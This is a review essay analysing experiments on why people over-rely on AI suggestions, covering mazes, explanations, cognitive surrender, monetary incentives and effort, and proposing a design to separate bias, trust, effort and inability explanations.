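### Mazes with four exits

Vasconcelos and colleagues switched to mazes and ran five studies with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilots. Someone who chose at random among four exits would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a yes-or-no question.

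Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the AI's suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the mistake without solving the maze.

Participants first practised alone and with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. They then worked with the AI without feedback. People with easy and medium mazes did 30, six of them with a wrong suggestion. People with hard mazes did 15.

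To hold trust constant, the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, gave it no name or human traits, and called its answers "suggestions". They did this for every group, but seeing an explanation may itself change people's trust, so the groups could still have trusted the AI to different degrees. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the AI and how accurate they thought it was, but don't report whether the answers differed between groups.

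### Harder mazes and clearer explanations

In Study 1, 170 people saw only the AI's suggestion and another 170 also saw the highlighted path. Half of each group did easy and medium mazes, and the other half hard ones. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, includes the coefficients of a statistical model, which imply the overreliance rates below for a typical participant and maze. The last column, from the 2023 analysis, compares the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion without the path to the odds with it.

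| Maze | Suggestion only | With highlighted path | Ratio of the odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Hard | 67% | 27% | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |

A ratio of 1 would mean the path made no difference. As predicted, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones, and the path greatly reduced it on hard mazes. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, but the interval includes 1, so they could not confirm it. The path may have had a smaller effect there that the study was too small to detect.

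People almost never accepted a wrong suggestion on an easy maze, so the explanation had no overreliance to reduce. Vasconcelos and colleagues still count the lack of a difference on easy mazes as a success, because it matches earlier findings that explanations don't help. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, however, people accepted many wrong answers and explanations still didn't help. The easy mazes therefore don't reproduce the result that the framework is supposed to explain.

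The researchers also expected the path to make less difference on hard mazes to people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking and might check the suggestions with or without it, but they found no such interaction. They did find one on medium mazes, but they hadn't planned that analysis, so it is weak evidence. If people overrely to avoid effort, those who enjoy effortful thinking should behave differently from those who don't, but this experiment gives little evidence of how.

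Study 2 tested whether the explanation has to be easy to follow. Another 170 people saw the AI's path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which contain the same information but take longer to trace. On both medium and hard mazes, their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high as for people who saw the highlighted path. The intervals were 1.7 to 16 on medium mazes and 2 to 13 on hard ones.

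People given written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation increases overreliance by making the AI look competent, since written directions should have done that too. However, the researchers compared these new recruits with people who had seen the highlighted path in Study 1, rather than randomly assigning people to the two kinds of explanation, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

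Study 3 tested whether a clear enough explanation could eliminate overreliance. On hard mazes, 16 new participants saw a path that stopped where the AI had gone through a wall, and 15 saw a path that turned blue at that point. The researchers compared them with 255 people from the earlier studies. None of the 15 who saw the path turn blue accepted a wrong suggestion.

That result is weaker than it sounds because each of these people saw only about three wrong suggestions. Even if 18% of all people would accept at least one, about 5% of groups of 15 would include no such person. The path also turned blue only when the AI was wrong, so participants could have learned during practice to treat blue as an error signal. Most defenders of the bias account would agree that people reject an answer when they see that it is wrong.

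### Seeing a mistake or choosing to look for it

These three studies do not show that people chose how much effort to put in. Suppose people look at every hard maze for 20 seconds, whatever the AI shows them. In that time, they catch 33% of its mistakes without the highlighted path and 73% with it. Overreliance would fall from 67% to 27%, as in Study 1, even though nobody chose to try harder. Twenty seconds may also be enough to solve an easy maze but not a hard one, so overreliance would rise with difficulty even if everyone were equally willing to check.

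Making a task harder changes people's ability to find mistakes as well as their willingness to look for them. Experimenters could separate the two effects by recording how long people look at each maze, or where they look. Vasconcelos and colleagues report neither measurement.

People also have less reason to trust themselves on harder mazes. The researchers kept easy mazes only if all six test solvers had got them right, and medium and hard mazes only if at least one had got them wrong. If the pilots included equal numbers of each size and people were nearly perfect on the easy mazes, their average accuracy of 83.5% implies about 75% on the others. In that case, the AI was more accurate than people on the harder mazes, and people following the acceptance rule would rely on it even if solving took no effort. So the rise in overreliance with difficulty also fits the trust account.

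The studies are stronger evidence against the strict versions of the bias and trust accounts. If people never started to check, because they had anchored on the suggestion or trusted the AI completely, a clearer path would not have helped them. It may not matter to a system designer whether clear explanations work by making mistakes easier to see or by making people more willing to look.

### Changing the reward

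Study 4 avoids the problem, because paying people more doesn't make a mistake easier to see. On hard mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw the highlighted path.

The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 2.5 times higher with a one-cent bonus than with a 50-cent bonus (interval 1.5 to 4.3). For example, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 28% of them at 50 cents. The highlighted path again greatly reduced overreliance.

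This behaviour makes financial sense. Participants in these studies earned a base payment of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, a check that always finds and corrects the mistake earns an average of 0.2 cents when the bonus is one cent, and 10 cents when it is 50 cents. At the base rate, participants earn 0.2 cents in less than a second and 10 cents in 30 seconds.

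This experiment is the best evidence in the series for the effort account. Each person worked at both levels of pay, so differences in ability between people can't explain the result. Differences in trust can't explain it either, unless the bonus changed what people believed about the AI. But the experiment doesn't rule out the softer version of the bias account, in which people start from the AI's answer and move further from it when they care more about being right. Seeing both bonuses may also have made people focus more on the money.

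The researchers don't report whether the larger bonus also made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. That matters because, in a later bonus experiment, Holstein and colleagues reduced people's reliance on an AI both where people did better than the AI and where they did worse.

### What people will give up for an explanation

In Study 5, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people value an explanation. They adapted cognitive effort discounting, a procedure in which people repeatedly choose between a harder task for a fixed reward and an easier one for less. Their 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits.

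The offer for the maze with an explanation started at 50 credits. It went up if the person turned it down and down if they took it. Each step was half the size of the one before, so the offer moved closer to the amount at which the person would have no preference. One person's choices might go like this:

| Choice | Credits with explanation | Person chooses | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No explanation, for 100 | 75 |
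| 2 | 75 | Explanation | 62.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | No explanation, for 100 | 68.75 |
| 4 | 68.75 | No explanation, for 100 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 71.9 | No explanation, for 100 | 73.4 |

This person would give up about 100 − 73.4 = 26.6 credits for the explanation, and that is its subjective utility. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't match this procedure. Under the formula, someone who took the explanation twice in a row would get a higher offer after the second time. If the researchers used it, their estimates may be distorted.)

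Half the participants compared the highlighted path on medium and easy mazes, and valued it 17 credits more on the medium ones (interval 5 to 29). The other half compared two kinds of explanation on medium mazes, and valued the highlighted path 19 credits more than written directions (interval 10 to 28). Both results match the framework's predictions.

However, participants may also have wanted explanations because they earned credits for correct answers, and an explanation could help them get more right. Someone who expected to be right 75% of the time without the path and always with it would expect 0.75 × 100 = 75 credits without it, so they would give up 25 credits for the path even if they didn't mind the effort. The coefficients in the workshop paper imply that the average participant gave up 25 to 27 credits for the path on medium mazes. The study shows that people know which explanations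 are useful, but not that they want them to save effort.

The researchers also did not test whether the people who valued an explanation most overrelied less when they had it. They inferred this link from how other participants behaved in the earlier studies. People were willing to pay for the highlighted path on medium mazes, even though Study 1 had not found that it reliably reduced overreliance there.

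### A strategy people may not know they have

Vasconcelos and colleagues call overreliance a strategic choice, but also write that people weigh the costs and benefits subconsciously. The 2022 version of their paper called it an "unconscious strategic choice". If people don't know that they are choosing, "strategic" can only mean that their behaviour changes with effort and reward as if they had weighed the two.

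A habit could produce some of the same behaviour. Someone who has often found checking tedious and rarely caught a mistake may stop checking without weighing the effort against the benefit. But such a habit should change slowly, as people experience the results. In Study 4, people's behaviour changed with the size of the bonus, although they got no feedback on their answers during the main phase. They must have taken the new reward into account, even if they couldn't have said how.

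Whether the choice is conscious matters because a lawyer who knowingly skips a check can tell a colleague which citations still need one, while a lawyer who skips it without noticing may believe they checked everything. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to describe how they had decided between using the AI and doing the maze themselves. Those answers might show how many people chose consciously, but the researchers report very little of them.

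An unconscious choice about effort is also harder to distinguish from a bias that people can partly correct when more is at stake. But researchers could use the effort account to make more precise predictions, such as how large a bonus would make a 30-second check worthwhile, if they also measured how much each person dislikes checking.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work

Another way to separate willingness from ability is to make rejecting an answer more work without changing how easy its mistakes are to see. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,784 people. Participants checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Half only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. The other half also had to enter the right figure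 whenever they marked one as incorrect.

People who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's rejected fewer figures, and so accepted more wrong ones. The effort account predicts this, since accepting a wrong figure saved them from having to replace it. Beck and colleagues attribute the result to "cognitive shortcuts" in their abstract, and elsewhere they describe the tendency as weak.

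The extra work increased overreliance, but these people also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

Avoiding work may be only part of the explanation. People who have to find the right figure must look at the table again, and may discover that the AI was right. Others may correctly suspect a mistake but accept the AI's figure because they can't find a better one. Requiring people to find the right figure therefore changed what they learned as well as how much work they had to do.

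People's ability limited how many mistakes they caught. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Being more willing to check would not have helped someone who didn't understand those rules.

Beck and colleagues also varied people's early experience of the AI. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people judged the remaining seven. The trust account predicts that three mistakes in a row would make people more careful. But participants don't seem to have received any feedback, so many may not have noticed the mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no effect either.

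The strongest predictor of performance was how people felt about AI and automation, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week before the task. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This fits the trust account, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables. People can also like AI without believing that a particular system is accurate.

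### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an extremely long time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

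Whether people can verify an answer depends on the task as well as the kind of explanation. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can settle the question by highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights some praise in it, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

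This argument is about whether people can check an AI's answer, while the effort account is about whether they are willing to. A list of the factors behind an AI's prediction that a defendant will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is right. A judge could not verify the prediction from that list however hard they tried, so a larger reward for accuracy would not help. When an explanation does make checking possible, people may still decide that it is too much work, as they seem to have done with the written directions.

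Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the human-AI team outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence did too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published. Judges who didn't know the results would provide a fairer test.

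Fok and Weld also propose a test of whether highlighting helps only when it lets people verify the AI's answer. The task is to find which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path from the start. They expect that highlighting only the path to the AI's chosen exit won't help, because people can't tell whether another exit is closer. Highlighting the shortest path to each exit should help, because people can compare the paths.

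Explanations from language models may not be getting easier to check as the models improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters could tell whether a model's answer was right after reading its justification. The measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that a rater would have judged correctly or incorrectly from the answer alone. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 and a perfect rater scores 1.

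Further training made models much more accurate but did not consistently raise this score. Of the seven models compared, the most accurate tended to score lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder for raters to spot. Most of the raters were themselves AI models, so the results may not apply to people. In a small study, 19 students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152.

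In the experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers. A 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cites this as evidence that making answers easier to check works differently from making them look authoritative. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) are less sure. In *Show me the evidence*, they suspect that the sources' reputation mattered more than their content, because few people in the experiment clicked the links.

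In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could click to open the documents behind the verdict, but couldn't see the names of the sources. They rated the documents as the most useful information available, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. This fits the effort account if people treated the explanation as a quicker substitute for reading the documents. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show whether access reduces overreliance.

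Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to a direct test in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models, with ten forms of help from a fact-checking AI. The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of people without help.

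On those difficult sentences, showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations made them more accurate without causing overreliance. Adding the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence did cause overreliance. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people judged the 280 sentences with only the evidence and the AI judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. This implies that accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 71% to about 85%.

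This supports Fok and Weld, since people did best with material they could use to check a sentence themselves. But hiding the verdict also removed the answer people might have anchored on or trusted too much, so the bias and trust accounts predict the same result. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and some of the other forms of help made them less accurate.

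## Paying people to be right

Paying people more for right answers gives them more reason to check an AI's answers but doesn't make its mistakes easier to see. If they then accept fewer wrong answers, as people did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, they must already have been able to catch some of those mistakes.

A clean test has to pay for right answers however people reach them, because a bonus for ignoring the AI would reduce agreement even among people who rely on it sensibly. It also has to keep everything except the pay the same, including what people learn about the AI. Finally, it needs a group without an AI at each level of pay, because people who earn more may try harder and make fewer mistakes of their own, which lowers measured overreliance even if the AI influences them just as much.

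### Paying people to work without the AI

Under the acceptance rule of Holstein and colleagues, people sometimes accept an answer that is less likely to be right than their own, because solving the problem takes effort. They propose paying for that effort, with a bonus θ for each right answer that a person reaches without accepting the AI's. A rational person then accepts if

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β),

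where λ is again the cost of the effort, γ the reward and β the penalty. If θ equals λ/P_H, the last term is zero, and the person accepts only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. Someone who would be right 85% of the time, and whose effort is worth $0.02, would need a bonus of about 2.4 cents.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or move to another screen, where the AI's answer disappeared and they chose a category themselves. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was stronger on ten, people were stronger on ten, and the two were about equal on the rest. They divided participants into three groups of 60 and paid them as follows:

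| Group | Accepting a right answer | Solving correctly when the AI has low confidence | Solving correctly when the AI has high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pay | 6p | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p | 3p |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but accuracy hardly changed:

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
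| Accepted it where the AI was stronger | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted it where people were stronger | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Acceptance probably fell less overall than the first row suggests, because the researchers gave extra weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted. Simple averages across the three kinds of photograph would be about 48%, 21% and 33%.

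Most of the fall came from photographs where accepting the AI's answer was a good idea. The payments explain why. With the fixed bonus, people earned twice as much for a right answer if they solved the problem themselves. Ignoring effort, they should have accepted the AI's answer only if it was at least twice as likely to be right as their own. With the targeted bonus, it had to be three times as likely to be right on the low-confidence photographs.

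Many participants also collected the bonus while still using the AI's help, by choosing to solve the problem and then entering the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of such matching answers at 17.3% with standard pay, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 45.4% with the fixed bonus. Some people will have reached the same answer as the AI on their own, which happens more often when people solve more problems, but several participants said they had copied for the money. Copying would also explain why accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.1% on the photographs where the AI was stronger, even though people with the fixed bonus accepted its answers less than half as often.

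The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but this looks like a statistical error. With 60 people per group, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations gives a t-statistic of about 0.5, while the paper reports 5.0. Significance usually requires about 2. Accuracy rose more where people were stronger than the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%, but by the same calculation this could also be chance. The targeted group also worked more slowly, and got an estimated 15.4 answers right per person, compared with 16.3 for standard pay, based on accuracy multiplied by the number of photographs finished.

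The experiment shows that people quickly change how they use an AI when the pay changes. It doesn't show that they check more carefully when being right matters more, because no group earned more just for being right. The people with standard pay, who accepted the AI's answers most often, also earned the most for accepting a right answer.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) paid people for right answers and proposed a theory of why they accept wrong ones. The theory adds System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's brain, to the fast and slow thinking of dual-process theory. In their theory, people can use System 3 to support their own thinking, as they might use a calculator (cognitive offloading), or they can adopt the AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny (cognitive surrender).

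Cognitive surrender describes what people do with an answer but doesn't explain why. Someone might stop thinking because the AI's fluent answer interrupts their own reasoning, because they believe the AI is better, or because thinking is tiring. Shaw and Nave favour the explanation that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so see less need to examine them. They also say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

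Three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind and a right one that takes some thought. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants with access to an AI could ask it about any problem, as often as they liked. Secret instructions made the AI give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the AI. Those with the AI consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

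| | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Much of the agreement with the AI's wrong answers would probably have occurred without it. People working alone got 54.2% of the problems wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones that most easily come to mind. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence. People consulted the AI on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong, so if the fall came entirely from the problems where they consulted it, the AI lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points.

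People with the AI were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those working alone), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They consulted the AI on 49.9% of the problems, compared with 53.9% for the others, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% and 74.6%). If people surrender to avoid effort, the time limit might be expected to raise both rates, because it leaves less time to think. But it also leaves less time to consult the AI.

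The third experiment offered 238 people $0.20 for each right answer, along with entry into a $20 lottery. They also learned after each problem whether they were right. Another 212 people received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone answered one of the seven problems without the AI, so the researchers could see how well people in each group did alone.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
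|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong answers after consulting it | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed the AI's right answers after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The bonus and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected the AI's wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. They probably did this by working through more of the problems themselves.

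Even with the bonus and feedback, people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. A wrong AI lowered their accuracy by about 19 points (from 64.2% to 45.5%), compared with about 12 points (from 42.4% to 30.7%) without the bonus and feedback. People had become better at the problems, so they had more right answers to lose. The larger drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank.

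Shaw and Nave changed the pay and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much effect each one had. Jones and colleagues found that feedback alone can have a large effect. People can learn from it that an AI makes mistakes, and also that a problem is a trick question. But people in the third experiment had little chance to learn about this AI. If they consulted it on about half of the six problems where it was available, they would have seen only one or two wrong answers.

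Shaw and Nave define surrender as accepting an answer with minimal scrutiny, but they count it whenever someone consults the AI and follows a wrong answer. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they surrendered 73.2% of the time across the experiments, and 57.9% of the time with the bonus and feedback. This count would include someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem and found the AI's wrong explanation convincing, but not someone who copied a right answer without reading it.

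### Penalties for wrong answers

People outside the laboratory can often avoid a mistake by saying that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants this option and sometimes charged them for wrong answers. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the language model would make up an answer, and its answers were almost always wrong.

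In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. When people could ask the AI, they declined to answer 6% and 3%.

The next three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for saying "I don't know". The researchers explained this rule only at the start of one experiment, but repeated it with every question in the other two. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people couldn't choose whether to see it.

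| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule explained once** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| **Rule repeated** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| **Rule repeated, AI's answer automatic** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
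| Answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Paying people to be right made them rely on the AI less. When the researchers repeated the rule, people asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. In the last two experiments, paying people restored about a third of the accuracy they had lost by having the AI. Feedback can't explain this improvement, because people didn't learn whether their answers were right. These experiments are therefore better evidence about pay than Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

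People still made very poor use of the option to decline. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Going by the figures in the table, people with the AI lost about six cents per question on average, and people without it lost about one cent. Both groups would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be called sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had the AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident in their answers on average. Someone who really had that chance of being right would gain an average of 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents by answering, so most of these participants were right to answer, given what they believed.

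Their beliefs were badly wrong but understandable. The researchers tried the same questions on three leading models, which all failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. People who are used to such models might reasonably expect good answers to questions about films. The trust account can therefore explain most of the remaining overreliance without assuming a bias towards answers that people had reason to doubt. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether trust, effort or the fluency of the AI's answers was responsible.

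### When higher stakes do not help

Two other experiments did not find that money reduced overreliance. Jain and colleagues reported one in an appendix to their work on checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. People who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The fact-checking AI had low confidence on all of the sentences.

The bonus raised the accuracy of people working without the AI from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. It did not help people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Their odds of judging these sentences correctly were 54% lower than those of people without the AI when there was no bonus, and 67% lower when there was one.

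The mistakes could be found, since people without the AI judged most of the sentences correctly and did better when they could earn a bonus. Seeing the AI's verdict somehow stopped the extra motivation from helping. Anchoring could explain this, and so could a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict. But the bonus was also a fairly weak incentive for many people. Average accuracy was around 70%, and someone who improved from 65% to 75% still earned nothing extra. The researchers also tested the group with the bonus and AI help a week after the comparison groups.

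In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that higher stakes increased overreliance. The 52 participants judged from computer-generated X-rays whether imaginary creatures were ill. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that was right on 28 of them. One group could earn £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%. The other could earn £4.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Johnson also told the first group that the illness was mild and the second that it was life-threatening.

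The group with higher stakes took longer over each decision with the AI, but accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. This is hard to explain as a choice about money. Always agreeing with the AI would give the right answer 70% of the time and earn about £1 in the lower-stakes group, but nothing in the higher-stakes group. People with higher stakes therefore had more reason to look for the AI's mistakes, and they had seen it make six in 20 practice images.

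Johnson suggests the images were hard enough to leave people unsure of their judgments. Under pressure, they may have deferred to the AI or let it share the responsibility. But the experiment was small and changed the description of the illness along with the pay. The clearest measure of the AI's harm is how often people kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The median was 33% with higher stakes and 42% with lower stakes, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

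### Why some overreliance survives

Paying people for correct answers often reduces overreliance, but no experiment has eliminated it by paying them more. One explanation for the overreliance that remains is bias, on the reasoning that people would have avoided these mistakes for money if they could, but there are at least three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the stakes were small. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 95% of the time and can earn $0.20 for a right answer, as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Ignoring the lottery, a check that always finds and corrects a mistake is worth only 0.05 × $0.20, or one cent, on average. They might reasonably decide that one cent isn't worth a minute of hard thinking.

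Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether much larger sums remove biases, though their study did not involve AI. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several standard tests of reasoning. Some could earn about $1.30 for a right answer and others about $130, which was more than a typical student's monthly income. The larger bonus made people spend about 40% longer on the problems but did not significantly reduce mistakes on most of them. Even with the larger bonus, people got 40% to 90% of answers wrong, depending on the test.

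The larger bonus significantly improved performance only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Shaw and Nave used the same kind of problem, so a bigger bonus might well have reduced overreliance further in their experiment. It probably wouldn't have eliminated overreliance, because many people failed these problems even with a month's income at stake.

Enke and colleagues also tested anchoring. They used the last digit of each person's phone number to set a high or low number, and then asked questions such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. People's estimates moved towards the number, and the larger bonus did not significantly reduce this effect. Mistaken trust can't explain the effect, because people could see that the number was arbitrary.

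This is evidence against the idea that people anchor only because adjusting further isn't worth the effort. If that were the whole explanation, a bonus 100 times larger should have made a clear difference. But most people know very little about the distance to Jupiter, so thinking longer may not have brought them closer to the right answer. A better test would show people an AI's wrong answer to a problem they know how to solve.

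People may also be unable to detect the mistake. Enke and colleagues think this explains much of their result, because many people don't know how to approach some of the problems, however hard they try.

Inability only partly explains the results of the film experiments. When the researchers repeated the rule with every question, people with money at stake answered 27% of questions correctly without the AI but only 14% to 16% with it. Those with the AI must have given up many answers they would have got right alone. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, and people may sensibly abandon a guess for an answer they think is probably right.

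The remaining explanation is that people expect the AI to be right most of the time. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues told participants how often the AI would be wrong, and both made it wrong much more often than people would expect from experience. A larger bonus doesn't correct that expectation, so if people still rely too much on the AI when offered one, that is only weak evidence of bias unless the experimenters know how accurate people believe the AI is.

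### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by combining parts of the existing designs. Participants would first solve problems alone, for a large bonus. Later they would see the same problems with an AI's answers, as in Johnson's experiment, where people in pilot tests did not notice that the images were repeated. The researchers could then look separately at the AI's mistakes on problems that each person had solved correctly alone, since the person was able to catch those.

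The researchers would choose an AI that was less accurate than the participants and, before the second round, truthfully tell them how often it was right. For each problem, they would ask participants how likely the AI's answer was to be right and how likely their own was. They would randomly vary the bonus for a right answer from a few cents to a large sum, give no feedback, and record how long participants spent on each problem.

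| Main cause of the remaining overreliance | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Small stakes | Overreliance keeps falling as the bonus rises, and people spend longer on the problems |
| Mistakes that people can't detect | Overreliance is rare on problems that people solved alone, and common on the others |
| Expecting the AI to be right | People accept wrong answers that they rate as more likely to be right than their own |
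| Bias | People accept answers that they rate as less likely to be right than their own, even for a large bonus |

The last two rows are harder to tell apart than they look in the table, because seeing the AI's answer could distort people's ratings. Someone who anchors on a wrong answer may come to believe it. To detect this, the researchers could also vary whether people see the AI's answer before or after the problem, and compare the ratings.

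Researchers can limit the cost of large bonuses. Enke and colleagues ran their study where $130 was a very large sum to participants, and paid each person for only one randomly chosen answer.

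## When people misjudge what effort costs and what checking is worth

People who accept fewer wrong answers when accuracy pays better must be weighing effort against reward in some way, but they may misjudge either one. Someone might dread a check that would take ten seconds, or skip one because they wrongly assume it wouldn't find anything. This suggests a mixed account of overreliance, in which people choose how much effort to make, as the effort account claims, but base that choice on mistaken estimates.

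On the trust account, people misjudge accuracy, but they can also misjudge effort. Suppose someone knows that they would be right 85% of the time alone and that their AI is right 80% of the time. They expect the effort of solving a problem to cost them the equivalent of $0.02, but it actually costs $0.01. By the acceptance rule of Holstein and colleagues, they should solve the problem themselves whenever a right answer earns more than $0.20, but they will do so only when it earns more than $0.40.

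| Reward for a right answer | Best choice | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Accept | Accept |
| $0.30 | Solve | Accept |
| $0.50 | Solve | Solve |

This person already knows how accurate the AI is, so telling them would change nothing. They would need to learn how little effort the problem takes.

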